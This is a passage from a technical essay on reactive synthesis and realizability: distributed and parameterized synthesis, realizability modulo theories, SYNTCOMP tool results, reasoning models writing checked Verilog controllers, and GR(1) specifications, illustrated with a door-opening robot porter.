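- If both porters start writing together and have had equally many signals, they write the same configuration.
- If they start together and one is a signal ahead, it writes the configuration that comes directly after the other's.

When porter 2 gets its second signal, porter 1 may be getting its first and writing the initial configuration, in which case porter 2 has to write the next one. Porter 2 can't see whether this is happening, so it must write the machine's second configuration every time. The same goes for porter 1 at its second signal. At its third signal, a porter has to allow for the other being at its second, and so on. Each porter therefore has to write out the machine's true computation, one configuration per signal. A final rule requires both to reach the halting state eventually, which they can do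 only if the machine halts.

A single robot had to write its copies of the tape one after another, and the n-bit addresses in the formula limited the tape to 2^n cells. Two porters write consecutive configurations side by side, so the formula only has to compare cells that appear at almost the same time. The tape can therefore be as long as the machine needs.

Letting the porters watch each other doesn't help in general. *Uniform Distributed Synthesis*, by Finkbeiner and Schewe, extends the proof to agents that see each other's outputs, by requiring each agent to encrypt its output with a key that only it receives.

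### When one porter knows all that the other knows

The proof fails if porter 1 can see both buttons, because it then knows everything porter 2 knows and can predict what porter 2 will do. Finkbeiner and Schewe turned this into an exact test for agents that run on a common clock. Two agents form an information fork if each receives, directly or through others, information from the environment that the other can't deduce. Realizability is decidable for a network if and only if the network contains no information fork, and checking for forks takes polynomial time. A chain in which each agent passes messages to the next has no fork. A ring in which messages travel both ways has no fork with four agents but has one with five.

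Without a fork, an algorithm can rank the agents by how much they know. It merges equally informed agents and drops messages from less informed agents to better informed ones, who could have predicted them. Then it eliminates the agents one level at a time, starting with the best informed. By the bounds in Schewe's *Synthesis of Distributed Systems* (2008), LTL synthesis takes the usual two exponentials with one level of knowledge, and each further level adds another. With two levels, 2^(2^(2^n)) has 19,729 digits at n = 4. Pnueli and Rosner proved a matching lower bound for chains, so no fixed number of exponentials is enough for all chains.

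The problem is also harder without a shared clock. Schewe shows that if agents run at their own speeds, it is decidable only when there is a single program to find. Letting agents share more information can help. In *Asynchronous Games over Tree Architectures*, Genest, Gimbert and colleagues (2012) let agents exchange everything they know about the past whenever they interact. Realizability is then decidable if the links between agents form a tree, though the complexity grows by one exponential with each level of the tree.

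People can also remove a fork by hand. If someone fixes porter 1's program in advance, say "open on odd steps", finding a program for porter 2 is decidable. A negative answer then shows only that no program for porter 2 works with that one. In their work on semi-automatic synthesis, Finkbeiner and Schewe instead ask a person to split the joint instruction into one guarantee per agent. In their example, two processes share a resource, and each guarantees to use it only when permitted and to keep releasing it. Software can check that each agent can keep its own guarantee whatever the others do, and that the guarantees together imply the original instruction. Every realizable joint instruction has such a split, but no algorithm can always find one or report that none exists, since that would decide the original problem.

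### However many doors there are

A manufacturer may want one porter program for every building: "answer every request and never have two doors open, however many doors there are". Jacobs and Bloem write this with a variable number of clients:

∀i. G(rᵢ → F gᵢ) ∧ ∀i ≠ j. G(¬gᵢ ∨ ¬gⱼ)

Solving the problem separately for 2 doors, 3 doors and so on never covers all buildings, and with existing tools the computation needed rises steeply with each door. A single recipe for any number of doors would settle every case. One such recipe is to put identical porters in a ring and have them pass a token, where each porter may open its door only while it holds the token.

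Checking such a recipe can be surprisingly easy. Jacobs and Bloem use a theorem of Emerson and Namjoshi about token rings, which applies if the formula doesn't use "next" and the token keeps moving. If each requirement concerns one door, a program that works in rings of up to two porters works in rings of every size. For requirements on any two doors, such as the ban on opening both, checking rings of up to four porters is enough.

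Finding the recipe is still undecidable. Porters learn from the token when to take a step but not what the others have seen, so even a ring of two can be made to write out a Turing machine's computation. The undecidability therefore comes from the porters' separate views, not from the number of doors. If every requirement concerns only one door, the problem is decidable, because an algorithm can replace the rest of the ring with the assumption that the token always comes back. In other cases, Jacobs and Bloem search through larger and larger controllers. The search succeeds whenever a solution exists and runs forever otherwise. *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study* (2014) applies this approach to AMBA AHB, a standard for communication between parts of a chip.

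### Numbers instead of yes-or-no facts

A controller can handle "Never let more than 30 people into the airlock" by treating the counts from 0 to 30 as 31 separate states. The problem is harder for "Let out exactly as many people as came in" because that instruction sets no upper limit on the count.

LTL modulo theories allows comparisons between numbers where ordinary LTL has only yes-or-no propositions. Rodríguez and Sánchez's *Realizability Modulo Theories* gives an example in which the environment picks a number x at each step and the agent then picks a number y. If x is below 2, y must be above 1 at the next step. If x is at least 2, y must be below x at the same step. If the numbers must be whole, the environment can win by playing 0 and then 2, because y must then be above 1 and below 2. If they can be any real numbers, the agent can meet both requirements by always playing 1.5.

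The environment has infinitely many moves, but with whole numbers only three cases matter: x below 2, x equal to 2 and x above 2. Rodríguez and Sánchez replace each comparison with a yes-or-no variable and add a formula that records which combinations the agent can bring about in each case. The result is an ordinary LTL specification that is realizable exactly when the original is. This works for any kind of arithmetic in which a program can decide statements of the form "there are values such that, for all other values, …". Examples are whole numbers with addition, and real numbers with addition and multiplication.

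Each comparison may involve only values from the same step, though. If a formula can express that a count is one higher than at the previous step, it can describe a machine with two counters, and such machines can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. Realizability is then undecidable even for one agent that sees everything.

*Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (Gacek, Katis and colleagues, 2015) gives a partial method for specifications that link one step to the next. For n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the method runs two checks. The first is whether the agent can start somewhere and keep responding correctly for n steps. If it can't, the specification is unrealizable. The second is whether every permitted run of n steps can continue for one more. If both checks succeed, the specification is realizable.

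The method may never stop, whether or not the specification is realizable. Suppose the agent must pick a starting number, lower it by one at each step and never go below zero. This specification is unrealizable, but the first check succeeds for every n because the agent can start at n. Now suppose the agent may move from any number except 0 to any number. This specification is realizable because the agent can stay at 1, but the second check always fails because some permitted runs end at 0.

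A method like this can still be useful. Gacek and colleagues had six teams of graduate students specify the software for a simple microwave oven. All six used the requirements on their system's parts to prove that the system was safe, but only one team's requirements could be implemented. One of the other five required the remaining cooking time to fall during cooking but to stay the same while the keypad was enabled and nobody pressed a button. An earlier tool had missed this conflict because it tested only whether the requirements were satisfiable.

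### What "undecidable" adds to "intractable"

For an ordinary LTL instruction, an agent can work out in advance a number of steps, perhaps absurdly large, after which it is sure to have an answer. For an undecidable problem, no program can compute such a limit. In the case of the two porters, a program can go through all pairs of finite controllers, smallest first, and model-check each pair. If some pair obeys the instruction, the program will find it. If there were also a rule for computing, from any instruction, the longest a successful search could take, the program could search for that long and answer "no" if it had found nothing. That would decide an undecidable problem, so no such rule exists. A year of searching without success therefore doesn't by itself show that the porters can't obey.

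Many individual cases are still easy to settle, as the odd-and-even porters show. Undecidability means no method works for every instruction, but it doesn't determine how often a partial method will succeed on those people actually give.

| Variant | Complexity (for LTL unless stated) | Source of the extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees everything | 2EXPTIME; CTL EXPTIME; CTL* 2EXPTIME | baseline |
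| Hidden facts | the same three bounds | sets of possible situations, which add no further exponential |
| Environment can withdraw its options | LTL unchanged; CTL 2EXPTIME; CTL* 3EXPTIME | what is "possible" depends on the options left |
| Several agents on a common clock, no information fork | decidable; one more exponential per extra level of knowledge | each level has to act on less information |
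| Several agents with an information fork | undecidable | separate views force the agents to write out a computation |
| Several agents without a common clock | undecidable | agents can't rely on each other's timing |
| Any number of agents in a token ring | undecidable; decidable if each requirement concerns one agent | separate views again |
| Numbers compared within a step | decidable for many kinds of arithmetic | translation into yes-or-no facts |
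| Numbers carried from step to step | undecidable | counters can carry out any computation |

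## How often does the worst case arise in practice?

The doubly exponential (2EXPTIME) bound gave synthesis a reputation as "hopelessly intractable" and discouraged practitioners from using it on systems of any real size, according to *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011). Moshe Vardi has long argued that this was a mistake. In *Safraless Compositional Synthesis* (2006), Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi call the argument from this bound "not compelling" and give two reasons.

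The program MONA decides statements in a logic where the worst-case running time grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height, which is far worse than 2EXPTIME. People use it anyway, because the inputs that cause such running times rarely come up.

The other reason is that theorists state the running time of synthesis in terms of the formula's length alone, but state that of model checking in terms of both the formula and the finished system. Some formulas can only be fulfilled by systems whose size is doubly exponential in the formula's length. Even if someone designed such a system by hand, checking it would take doubly exponential time. In that sense, Kupferman and colleagues say, synthesis is no harder than verification.

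This second argument is weaker than it looks because it measures a controller's size by its number of states. In the memory task, a programmer who noticed the pattern would do far better than a method that lists states. The argument still holds for instructions whose smallest controllers are huge even when written as circuits.

Kupferman and colleagues thought hardly anyone used synthesis because the algorithms were bad in practice, especially Safra's method for turning a guessing automaton into a deterministic one. Vardi's slides for *The Siren Song of Temporal Synthesis* cite a 2005 experiment in which a guessing automaton with 9 states became a deterministic one with 1,059,057. The theory also assumed a complete specification at the start, whereas in real projects people keep adding, deleting and changing requirements, as they do with the standing orders a porter collects over a year.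 Kupferman, though on that side of the dispute, did not dismiss complexity altogether. *Recent challenges and ideas in temporal synthesis* (Kupferman, 2012) lists it among the reasons for slow industrial uptake, along with the algorithms and the lack of good ways to build a system up from parts.

How often people write hard formulas is an empirical question, and the best data on it come from a competition.

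### What the competition shows

SYNTCOMP is an annual contest for synthesis tools. Its main LTL track in 2025 had 1,586 specifications, many of them for hardware components such as arbiters. Ltlsynt, a tool based on heavily optimised automata, won by solving 1,297, and SemML came second with 1,295. *Natural Synthesis* (Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues, 2026) reports that each tool had 60 minutes and 160 GB of memory per specification. Both tools therefore solved about 82% of the specifications, even though the worst case for LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME.

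The difference of two says little about which tool is better. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop (2026), in *SemML 2.0*, report that some new benchmarks triggered a crash in SemML that was trivial to fix. They reran four tools on nearly the same set, 1,585 specifications, with a limit of 30 minutes (which they give as the competition's own limit):

| Tool | Solved, yes-or-no answer only | Solved, with a circuit where one exists |
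|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,375 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,330 |
| SemML, previous version | 1,361 | 1,273 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,213 |

The spread of difficulty is more informative than the ranking. All four tools solved 924 of the specifications in under 10 seconds, while no tool solved any of another 128 within half an hour. The tools differ mainly on the remaining specifications, about a third of the set.

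SemML does well because it rarely builds the whole automaton. It builds a few states, checks whether either side can already force a win in the part built so far, and continues if neither can. Each state has a formula describing what remains to be fulfilled, and a machine-learning model uses these formulas to predict which states to build next. A bad prediction slows the search but can't produce a wrong answer, since the game solver still has to find a winning strategy. Křetínský and colleagues trained the model only on artificial formulas, so its training data included none of the competition's formulas.

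They also credit newer translations from LTL to small deterministic automata, which avoid Safra's construction and which every winner of the LTL tracks since 2018 has used. The problem itself has not changed since the million-state automaton of 2005, so some of the old pessimism was about Safra's construction.

### One number in the instruction

The 82% success rate is less reassuring than it would be for unrelated problems, because many of the 1,586 benchmarks are the same problem at different sizes. For example, ten of them specify a completion detector, which must signal after every client has reported at least once since the last signal. The largest has 27 clients.

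Schmitt and colleagues collected 57 such families and took the largest version of each that appears in the competition. ltlsynt and SemML each solved 19 of these, or a third.

The completion detector's controller has to remember which clients have reported, and with 27 clients there are about 134 million possible sets. Yet going from 3 clients to 27 changes only one number in the instruction. Jacobs (2013) described the same pattern in lecture slides on an arbiter for a chip's communication bus. The best methods of the time had reached 16 devices, and synthesis time still grew "(double) exponentially".

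For the porter, this suggests that how an instruction sounds is a poor guide to its difficulty. "Answer every request and never open two doors" is trivial with two doors or fifty, because taking turns always works. "Ring the bell once everybody on the list has come in" sounds no more complicated, but the number of states doubles with every name on the list.

### A model that guesses and a program that checks

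Schmitt and colleagues instead gave each specification to a reasoning model (a language model that writes out intermediate working before it answers) and asked it to write the controller directly in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. They first removed comments, descriptions and names from the specification so that the model would get no hints from them.

The model had to decide for itself whether the specification was realizable. If so, it wrote a controller. If not, it wrote a counterstrategy as a module with inputs and outputs swapped.

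A program then translated the Verilog into a circuit and passed it to a model checker, which was limited to 10 minutes and 32 GB of memory. The checker either proves the circuit correct or returns a counterexample, a trace on which the circuit breaks the specification. If it returned a counterexample, the model received the trace and a request for a repair.

Suppose the model's first attempt at the porter opens door 1 whenever there is a request for it, and opens door 2 otherwise. The two doors are never open together, so the attempt meets the safety requirement. But the checker finds a trace where a visitor at door 1 presses the button at every step and a visitor at door 2 waits forever. Given this trace, the model only has to add one bit that records whose turn it is.

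Schmitt and colleagues ran two models at their highest reasoning settings:

| Model | First try | After one repair | After two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |

GPT-5.5 eventually solved 92% of the set, 170 more problems than the competition winner. Its 1,392 first-try answers were 640 controllers and 752 counterstrategies, so it succeeded both when a specification could be met and when it couldn't.

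SemML 2.0 is harder for GPT-5.5 to beat than the 2025 results. It gave 1,412 yes-or-no answers, which put it slightly ahead of GPT-5.5's first attempts, and GPT-5.5 overtakes it only with the help of counterexamples. Křetínský and colleagues also ran SemML 2.0 on an ordinary server, while the reasoning models run in data centres. But GPT-5.5 had to supply a checkable proof for every answer, including every "no".

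Together, the two sets of results imply that GPT-5.5 solved at least nine of the 128 specifications that none of the four conventional tools could solve, because its total is at least nine higher than the number that at least one tool solved. A timeout is therefore only weak evidence that a specification is inherently hard.

### How much the reasoning matters

GPT-5.5 can also run with less reasoning, or none. Schmitt and colleagues measured reasoning in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and counted first-try solutions at each setting:

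| Reasoning setting | Average reasoning tokens | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 123 |
| low | 1,025 | 911 |
| medium | 3,450 | 1,287 |
| high | 5,343 | 1,378 |
| highest | 6,892 | 1,392 |

The drop to 123 is the most informative number here. The competition's benchmarks are public, so the model may well have seen them in training, and removing the names doesn't rule that out. But a model that had simply memorised solutions should be able to write many of them down without any working, and this one mostly couldn't. Familiarity may still have helped, though I expect it matters less than the working does.

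The gains also shrink at higher settings. Going from low to medium roughly triples the tokens and adds 376 solutions, while going from medium to the highest setting doubles the tokens and adds 105.

### Why an earlier test came out the other way

Two months before *Natural Synthesis*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026), in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their test on the same competition's benchmarks, GPT-5 solved 229 specifications and ltlsynt solved 396. The set-ups were very different:

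| | Egolf and colleagues | Schmitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 433, all known to be realizable | 1,586, realizable or not |
| Best model and setting | GPT-5, medium reasoning | GPT-5.5, highest reasoning |
| Language of the answer | AIGER or SMV | Verilog |
| Time | 10 minutes for writing and checking together | 10 minutes for each check |
| Counterexamples | none; one attempt only | up to two rounds |
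| Solved | 229 (53%) | 1,467 (92%) |

Schmitt and colleagues list the earlier result as 229 out of 1,586, or 14%. This is misleading because GPT-5 was tested on only 433 of those specifications, so its success rate was 53%.

Even so, the gap is large, and Schmitt and colleagues name four causes in a short version of their paper for the SYNT 2026 workshop: the unrealizable specifications, the use of Verilog, the counterexamples and the larger reasoning budgets. The last two are probably not the main ones, because by the paper's own figures GPT-5.5 still solved 1,287, or 81%, at medium reasoning and with no counterexamples. The other possible causes are a newer model, a different language and a different mix of problems, and nobody has run the experiment that would separate them.

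The output language matters. Egolf and colleagues asked GPT-5 for each controller in both AIGER, which describes a circuit gate by gate, and SMV, which lets the author name variables and write formulas for how they change. GPT-5 solved 150 in AIGER and 229 in SMV. Most of the difference came from malformed files, of which there were 145 in AIGER and 51 in SMV. A person would probably also make more mistakes when writing a circuit as a list of numbered gates.

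Egolf and colleagues also tested Qwen, a much smaller model with 32 billion parameters, and let it retry for 10 minutes without telling it what was wrong. It solved 50 problems in SMV, one of them only on the 135th attempt. So repetition alone can't replace good guesses, at least with a model of this size.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro date from early 2026, and stronger models have appeared since, so the scores of these two are more likely to understate than overstate what a current model could do with the same checker.

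### Why guessing can succeed where calculation fails

None of this contradicts the lower bound, because guessing and checking can end without an answer, as it did for GPT-5.5 on 119 specifications.

The method works to the extent that controllers are easier to check than to find. Model checking is PSPACE-complete, but it avoids the most computationally demanding step of the classical algorithm, which is converting a nondeterministic automaton into a deterministic one.

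Guessing also requires that a short controller exists and that the guesser can think of it. For the completion detector, a tool that lists states would have to list 134 million, but the Verilog solution is only about 20 lines long. It stores 27 bits, sets a client's bit when that client reports, signals when all the bits are set, and then clears them. Hardware designers often write registers like this, so a model trained on their code has many examples to draw on. Of the 57 largest versions, the conventional tools solved 19, GPT-5.5 solved 41 on average over three runs, and Gemini solved about 38.

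With a checker, an agent doesn't have to trust the model. In Egolf and colleagues' test, 40 of the 361 SMV controllers that GPT-5 produced were readable but wrong. An agent that acted on its first idea would have run those 40. A checker would have rejected them, and the agent would have lost only some time.

Guesses can also show either that the porter can obey or that it can't. If it can't, a counterstrategy always exists, and a checker can confirm it just as it confirms a controller.

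### When the check is the slow part

Problems in PSPACE can still be hard, and the checker was often the bottleneck in these experiments. In Egolf and colleagues' test, it ran out of time on 41 of GPT-5's 361 SMV controllers. They reran it with a fresh 10 minutes for each, and it failed on all 41 again.

Egolf and colleagues found something similar with ltlsynt. They checked its circuits for consistency, even though the circuits are correct by construction. For 42 of the 396, the checker hadn't finished after 10 minutes, although ltlsynt had needed 4.6 seconds on average and never more than about five minutes to produce a circuit. In these cases synthesis was faster than verification, which is not what the complexity classes would suggest. This fits fairly well with what Vardi and his co-authors said in 2006.

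Schmitt and colleagues likewise report that in a significant share of their unsolved cases the check timed out, so some of those circuits may be correct. This makes little difference to an agent, because a controller that only might be correct is still a guess, and whether to run it depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

Some problems have no complete check. Schmitt and colleagues also asked models for controllers that work for any number of clients, a problem that is undecidable in general. Gemini solved about 38 of the 57 families with the help of counterexamples, and GPT-5.5 solved about 36. Here "solved" means only that the checker approved the controller at every size tested, up to the largest in the competition. A controller that works for 27 clients may still fail for 28 unless a theorem rules this out. Such a theorem exists for token rings, where a check of four porters can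 guarantee correctness at all sizes.

### Checking that one has understood

Schmitt and colleagues also wrote English descriptions of the 57 largest specifications and gave Gemini 3.1 Pro those instead of the formulas. They described the completion detector in a few sentences, stating that there are 27 clients and that the output may come on only after all of them have reported since it last came on.

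Gemini either wrote a circuit directly from the English or first translated the English into a formula and then wrote a circuit for that. Schmitt and colleagues checked each circuit against the original formula, which Gemini had not seen. The direct route gave 31.7 correct circuits on average over three runs, and the route through a formula gave 30. The same model had managed about 38 when given the correct formula. It therefore did worse from English, but still much better than the conventional tools, which solved 19 when given the formula.

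They then looked at the translations themselves. Two formulas are equivalent if no trace fulfils one and breaks the other. Small differences are easy to miss. "Every request gets an answer now or later", G(r1 → F g1), and "every request gets an answer at some later step", G(r1 → X F g1), look almost the same, but they disagree about a trace where the door opens in the same step as the only request and never again. To find such a trace, or prove that there is none, a program has to solve a satisfiability problem. The results, averaged over three runs, were:

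| Gemini's translation | Out of 57 |
|---|---|
| not a well-formed formula after three attempts | 12.7 |
| proved equivalent to the intended formula | 9.3 |
| proved different from it | 8.7 |
| comparison unfinished after 30 minutes | 26.3 |

The last row is the most relevant to instructions. For nearly half of the translations, half an hour of computing wasn't enough to establish whether the model had translated the sentence correctly, even with the right answer available for comparison. In practice, an agent has only the sentence and its own formula.

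The 8.7 aren't all mistakes. English is ambiguous, and some of these formulas may be reasonable readings, or stricter ones that would still produce a good circuit. Several malformed formulas also led to correct circuits. Schmitt and colleagues found that asking Gemini to fix its syntax could change a formula's meaning, because its revisions then focused on grammar.

The agent could instead check its circuit against its own formula. On average, 33.7 circuits passed this check, but only 25.7 of them were also proved correct against the ground truth. For the other 8, or about one in four, the agent would have had a valid proof that its circuit satisfied its formula, but no proof that the formula matched the instruction it had been given. The check is still useful because it catches errors in the circuit, but it can't catch errors made in translating the instruction into the formula.

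### Whose instructions, and how fast

People wrote most of the competition's benchmarks to describe a system they wanted to build, or to test a tool, and in both cases they expected an answer. They split requirements into readable parts and chose sizes that seemed worth attempting. This probably makes the benchmarks easier than random formulas, but random formulas wouldn't represent what people ask for well either. Nobody has systematically surveyed the instructions people give to robots, so we don't know what fraction of them SemML or GPT-5.5 would fail on.

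I would trust the success rates more for an agent that works for an engineer than for one that takes orders from anyone. The memory task needs only a short formula, and a visitor who wanted to keep the porter busy could look one up. A success rate of 92% on cooperative inputs doesn't measure how the agent would do on inputs chosen to be hard. Long-serving agents have a milder version of the same problem, since each new standing order has to be realizable together with all the earlier ones.

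The GPT models and ltlsynt also differ in speed. On a challenging specification, one call to GPT-5.5 at its highest setting takes about 4 minutes, and checking the result may take up to 10 more. Each repair adds another round. In the earlier test, GPT-5's successful SMV runs took 107 seconds on average, and the quickest took almost 14 seconds, compared with half a second for ltlsynt's quickest run.

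Whether this is too slow depends on when the instruction arrives. Once the porter has a controller, each move takes almost no time. If someone gives the order in the evening and the building opens in the morning, there is time for even an hour of synthesis per instruction. But if the order changes while two visitors are standing at the doors, the porter has perhaps a second or two before doing nothing becomes a decision. None of the reasoning-model runs that Egolf and colleagues timed finished that quickly.

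## Which instructions can be worked out quickly?

A porter that has only a second or two can't wait four minutes for a reasoning model, but it may not have to if its instructions are written in a suitable form. Much of the computation in synthesis goes into turning a nondeterministic automaton into a deterministic one, and some restricted languages make that step easy or unnecessary. The best known is GR(1) ("generalized reactivity of rank 1").

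### An instruction in six parts

A GR(1) specification makes assumptions about the environment and states guarantees for the agent. Each side has three parts: an initial condition, rules that relate each step to the next, and recurring goals, which are conditions that must be true infinitely often. The whole has the form

(θₑ ∧ G ρₑ ∧ GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) → (θₛ ∧ G ρₛ ∧ GF c₁ ∧ … ∧ GF cₙ)

Here θ stands for the initial conditions, ρ for the step-by-step rules, e for the environment, and s for the system, which is the agent. Each a and c is a condition on a single step. The formula means that if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold too.

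To put the porter into this form, let b1 mean that someone is standing in doorway 1, and let w1 mean that a request is waiting at door 1. The variables b2 and w2 mean the same for door 2.

| | Environment (assumptions) | Robot (guarantees) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial condition | no requests, nobody in a doorway | both doors shut, nothing waiting |
| Rules for each step | people can stand in a doorway only if its door was open one step earlier: G(X b1 → g1), G(X b2 → g2) | never both doors open: G ¬(g1 ∧ g2); a door stays open while someone stands in it: G(b1 → g1), G(b2 → g2) |
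| Recurring goals | each doorway is clear infinitely often: GF ¬b1, GF ¬b2 | infinitely often, no request is waiting at door 1, and the same for door 2: GF ¬w1, GF ¬w2 |

The original demand, "every request at door 1 eventually gets an answer", is not a recurring goal, because it connects two moments that may be far apart. The helper variable w1 bridges the gap. One more rule for the robot keeps it up to date:

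G(X w1 ↔ ((w1 ∨ X r1) ∧ ¬X g1))

A request is waiting after a step, making w1 true, if door 1 is still shut and the request has just come or was already waiting. If the robot ignores some request forever, w1 stays true from then on and GF ¬w1 fails. If the robot answers every request, w1 becomes false each time, so GF ¬w1 holds. The robot can always compute w1 from the previous and current steps, without guessing about the future.

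The usual algorithm treats the arrow as slightly stricter than an ordinary implication. The robot must follow its step-by-step rules for as long as the environment has followed its own, even if one of the recurring assumptions eventually fails. So if a visitor blocks a doorway forever, the robot still may not open both doors, though an ordinary implication would allow it. Bloem and colleagues prefer the strict reading because, under the ordinary one, an agent can sometimes succeed by breaking its own rules to make an assumption fail. They also show how to handle the ordinary reading by adding two variables that record whether each side has broken its rules.

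### Three nested fixed points

The algorithm computes the set of positions from which the robot can win, where a position gives the current value of every variable. Let Pre(S) be the positions from which the robot can force the next position to be in the set S, whatever the environment does. To compute a least fixed point, written μ, the algorithm starts with the empty set and adds positions until nothing changes. For a greatest fixed point, written ν, it starts with all positions and removes them until nothing changes.

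Let Zⱼ be the set of positions from which the robot can win if it is currently aiming at goal cⱼ. The algorithm computes the largest sets Z₁ to Zₙ that satisfy

Zⱼ = μY. ⋁ᵢ νX. [ (cⱼ ∧ Pre(Zⱼ₊₁)) ∨ Pre(Y) ∨ (¬aᵢ ∧ Pre(X)) ]

The sign ⋁ᵢ means "for at least one assumption aᵢ", and after the last goal comes the first again. The bracket gives the robot three ways to be in a good position:

- Goal cⱼ is true now, and the robot can move to a position from which it can win while aiming at the next goal.
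- The robot can move closer to such a position. Y is a least fixed point because this approach has to end after finitely many steps.
- The condition aᵢ is false now, and the robot can stay in X. X is a greatest fixed point because this may go on forever, in which case the environment has broken its assumption.

The outermost calculation, for the Z's, is a greatest fixed point because the robot must cycle through its goals forever.

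Suppose a request is waiting at door 1 while a visitor stands in doorway 2. The robot can't be sure of answering the request within any fixed number of steps, so a search that only measured the distance to the goal would never count this position as winning. The innermost calculation does count it, because either the visitor stays forever and the assumption about doorway 2 fails, or the visitor leaves and the robot shuts door 2 and opens door 1 in the same step.

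The resulting controller has to store only the current values of the variables and which goal it is pursuing. When it reaches one goal, it moves on to the next, so the porter attends to the doors in rotation.

### How quick is "polynomial"?

In the 2012 journal version of their paper, Bloem and colleagues give the running time as O(mnN²) symbolic steps, for m recurring assumptions, n recurring goals and N states. One symbolic step computes Pre for a whole set of states. With three nested fixed points, one would expect N³, and Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026) still quote that figure in *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces*. The better bound comes from starting each calculation from an earlier approximation instead of from scratch. An algorithm that handles states one at a time takes O(mnNT), where T is the number of possible moves between states.

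This is polynomial in the number of states, but the number of states is exponential in the number of variables. The porter has four variables per door, so each new door multiplies the number of states by 16:

| Doors | Variables | States (N) | m · n · N² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 256 | about 262,000 |
| 5 | 20 | about 1 million | about 2.7 × 10^13 |
| 10 | 40 | about 1.1 × 10^12 | about 1.2 × 10^26 |

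*The Reactive Synthesis Competition* therefore puts GR(1) in EXPTIME, one exponential below full LTL, in its 2016 report.

The last column gives an upper bound, which allows for rounds that each change the sets by only one state. The porter's sets stop changing after a few rounds, because an open door is only a move or two away once the doorway is clear. Tools also avoid listing states one by one by storing each set as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph of yes-or-no tests on the variables. The set "all positions with door 1 shut" needs only one test, however many positions it contains. Other sets have no compact diagram, which makes the symbolic steps slow.

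### What fits and what doesn't

GR(1) can express any assumption or guarantee that a deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise, even one that doesn't match GR(1)'s rigid form, because the automaton's state can become a helper variable, as with w1. *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016) describes GR(1) as an implication between such automata.

In particular, any condition about the past fits this form, though it needs roughly one helper bit per part of the formula. Some demands about the future become demands about the past if the agent waits. "If requests come at door 1 twice in a row, open it at the step after" spans three steps, but a robot that remembers the previous request can treat it as a rule about this step and the next.

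Bloem and colleagues use a lift as their example. Its buttons stay lit until the lift arrives, so the environment stores each request and no helper variable is necessary. The specification also forbids the lift to go up unless somebody has pressed a button, and requires it to return to the first floor when nobody is calling. A similar rule would stop the porter from opening doors in an empty building.

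"Eventually leave door 1 open for good", F G g1, does not fit as a guarantee, since no deterministic Büchi automaton recognises a condition of this kind. A less obvious case is "if requests at door 1 never stop, never stop opening it":

GF r1 → GF g1

This asks less of the robot than answering every request, because the robot may ignore any finite number of them. Yet the stronger demand fits as a guarantee and the weaker one doesn't. A single demand of this type causes no trouble, because GF r1 can go on the assumption side. But with two doors the result is

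(GF r1 ∧ GF r2) → (GF g1 ∧ GF g2)

and now the robot may neglect door 1 forever as soon as visitors stop coming to door 2. Conditions of this type, which computer scientists call Streett conditions, are the main loss that Bloem and colleagues name. An author can often avoid them by asking for more, here an answer to every request, though that changes the instruction.

Other instructions can be written in GR(1) only by making the specification much larger. The memory task with codes of n bits needs a deterministic automaton with 2^(2^n) states, so its GR(1) version needs at least 2^n helper bits. At n = 20, a short LTL formula becomes a GR(1) specification with more than a million variables. The algorithm is still polynomial in the number of states, but that number is again doubly exponential in n. Bloem and colleagues point out that GR(1) avoids the computationally demanding translation inside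 the solver because the specification's author supplies deterministic automata. This saves computation when those automata are small.

### Patterns, robots and a bus

Matthew Dwyer and colleagues collected 55 LTL patterns that are common in industrial specifications. One of them, in the porter's terms, would be "after the alarm goes on, nobody turns it off before the robot has checked the doors". In *GR(1) Synthesis for LTL Specification Patterns*, Maoz and Ringert found that almost all 55 fit into GR(1). Their program translates a pattern by building the smallest deterministic Büchi automaton for it, if one exists, and writing that automaton out as rules, a recurring goal and, where necessary, helper variables.

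This is good evidence about the instructions engineers write. Spoken orders to a robot may contain a different mix of instructions, although robot missions have been among the main uses of GR(1). *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) describes how to generate a controller from a model of the robot, a class of permitted environments and a task written in a fragment of LTL. The tasks include search and rescue, covering an area and avoiding collisions. Related work used the same approach to produce controllers for cars that look for a parking space on their own.

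Search-and-rescue missions fit naturally into the six parts. "Visit each location in the search area repeatedly" is a set of recurring goals, and a limit on how fast a lost person can move is a rule for the environment. Wiltsche (2018), in *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications*, suggests that polynomial synthesis might be fast enough to build a new controller during an operation, for example after someone attaches a new sensor. The thesis assumes an accurate, unchanging map, which is unrealistic in a burning building. A blocked corridor can make the instruction unrealizable, because visiting every location repeatedly requires a route from each one to every other. Using several robots also raises the undecidable problem of separate views, which Wiltsche avoids by fixing their communication protocol in advance.

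The best-documented hardware case is the arbiter that chooses which of up to 16 devices may use the AMBA chip bus. Bloem and colleagues specified it with 4 assumptions and 11 guarantees. Twelve of these 15 were already in the right form or nearly so, and the other three needed automata with three to six states.

On the computers of the time, synthesis took a few seconds for 2 devices, about an hour and a half for 10, and 21 hours for 12. Checking whether the specification was realizable took only a small fraction of that. Constructing the strategy took most of the time, especially reordering BDDs to keep them small. For 10 devices, the circuit was about a hundred times as large as one written by hand, whose size hardly depended on the number of devices. So an agent may learn quickly that it can obey but still wait a long time for a controller, which may then be too big for its hardware.

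### Tasks that end

Many instructions describe tasks that end. "Let in everyone on the list, then lock both doors" is complete once the doors are locked. LTLf, the version of LTL for finite traces, suits such tasks. The agent must reach a step at which the trace so far satisfies the formula, and may then stop.

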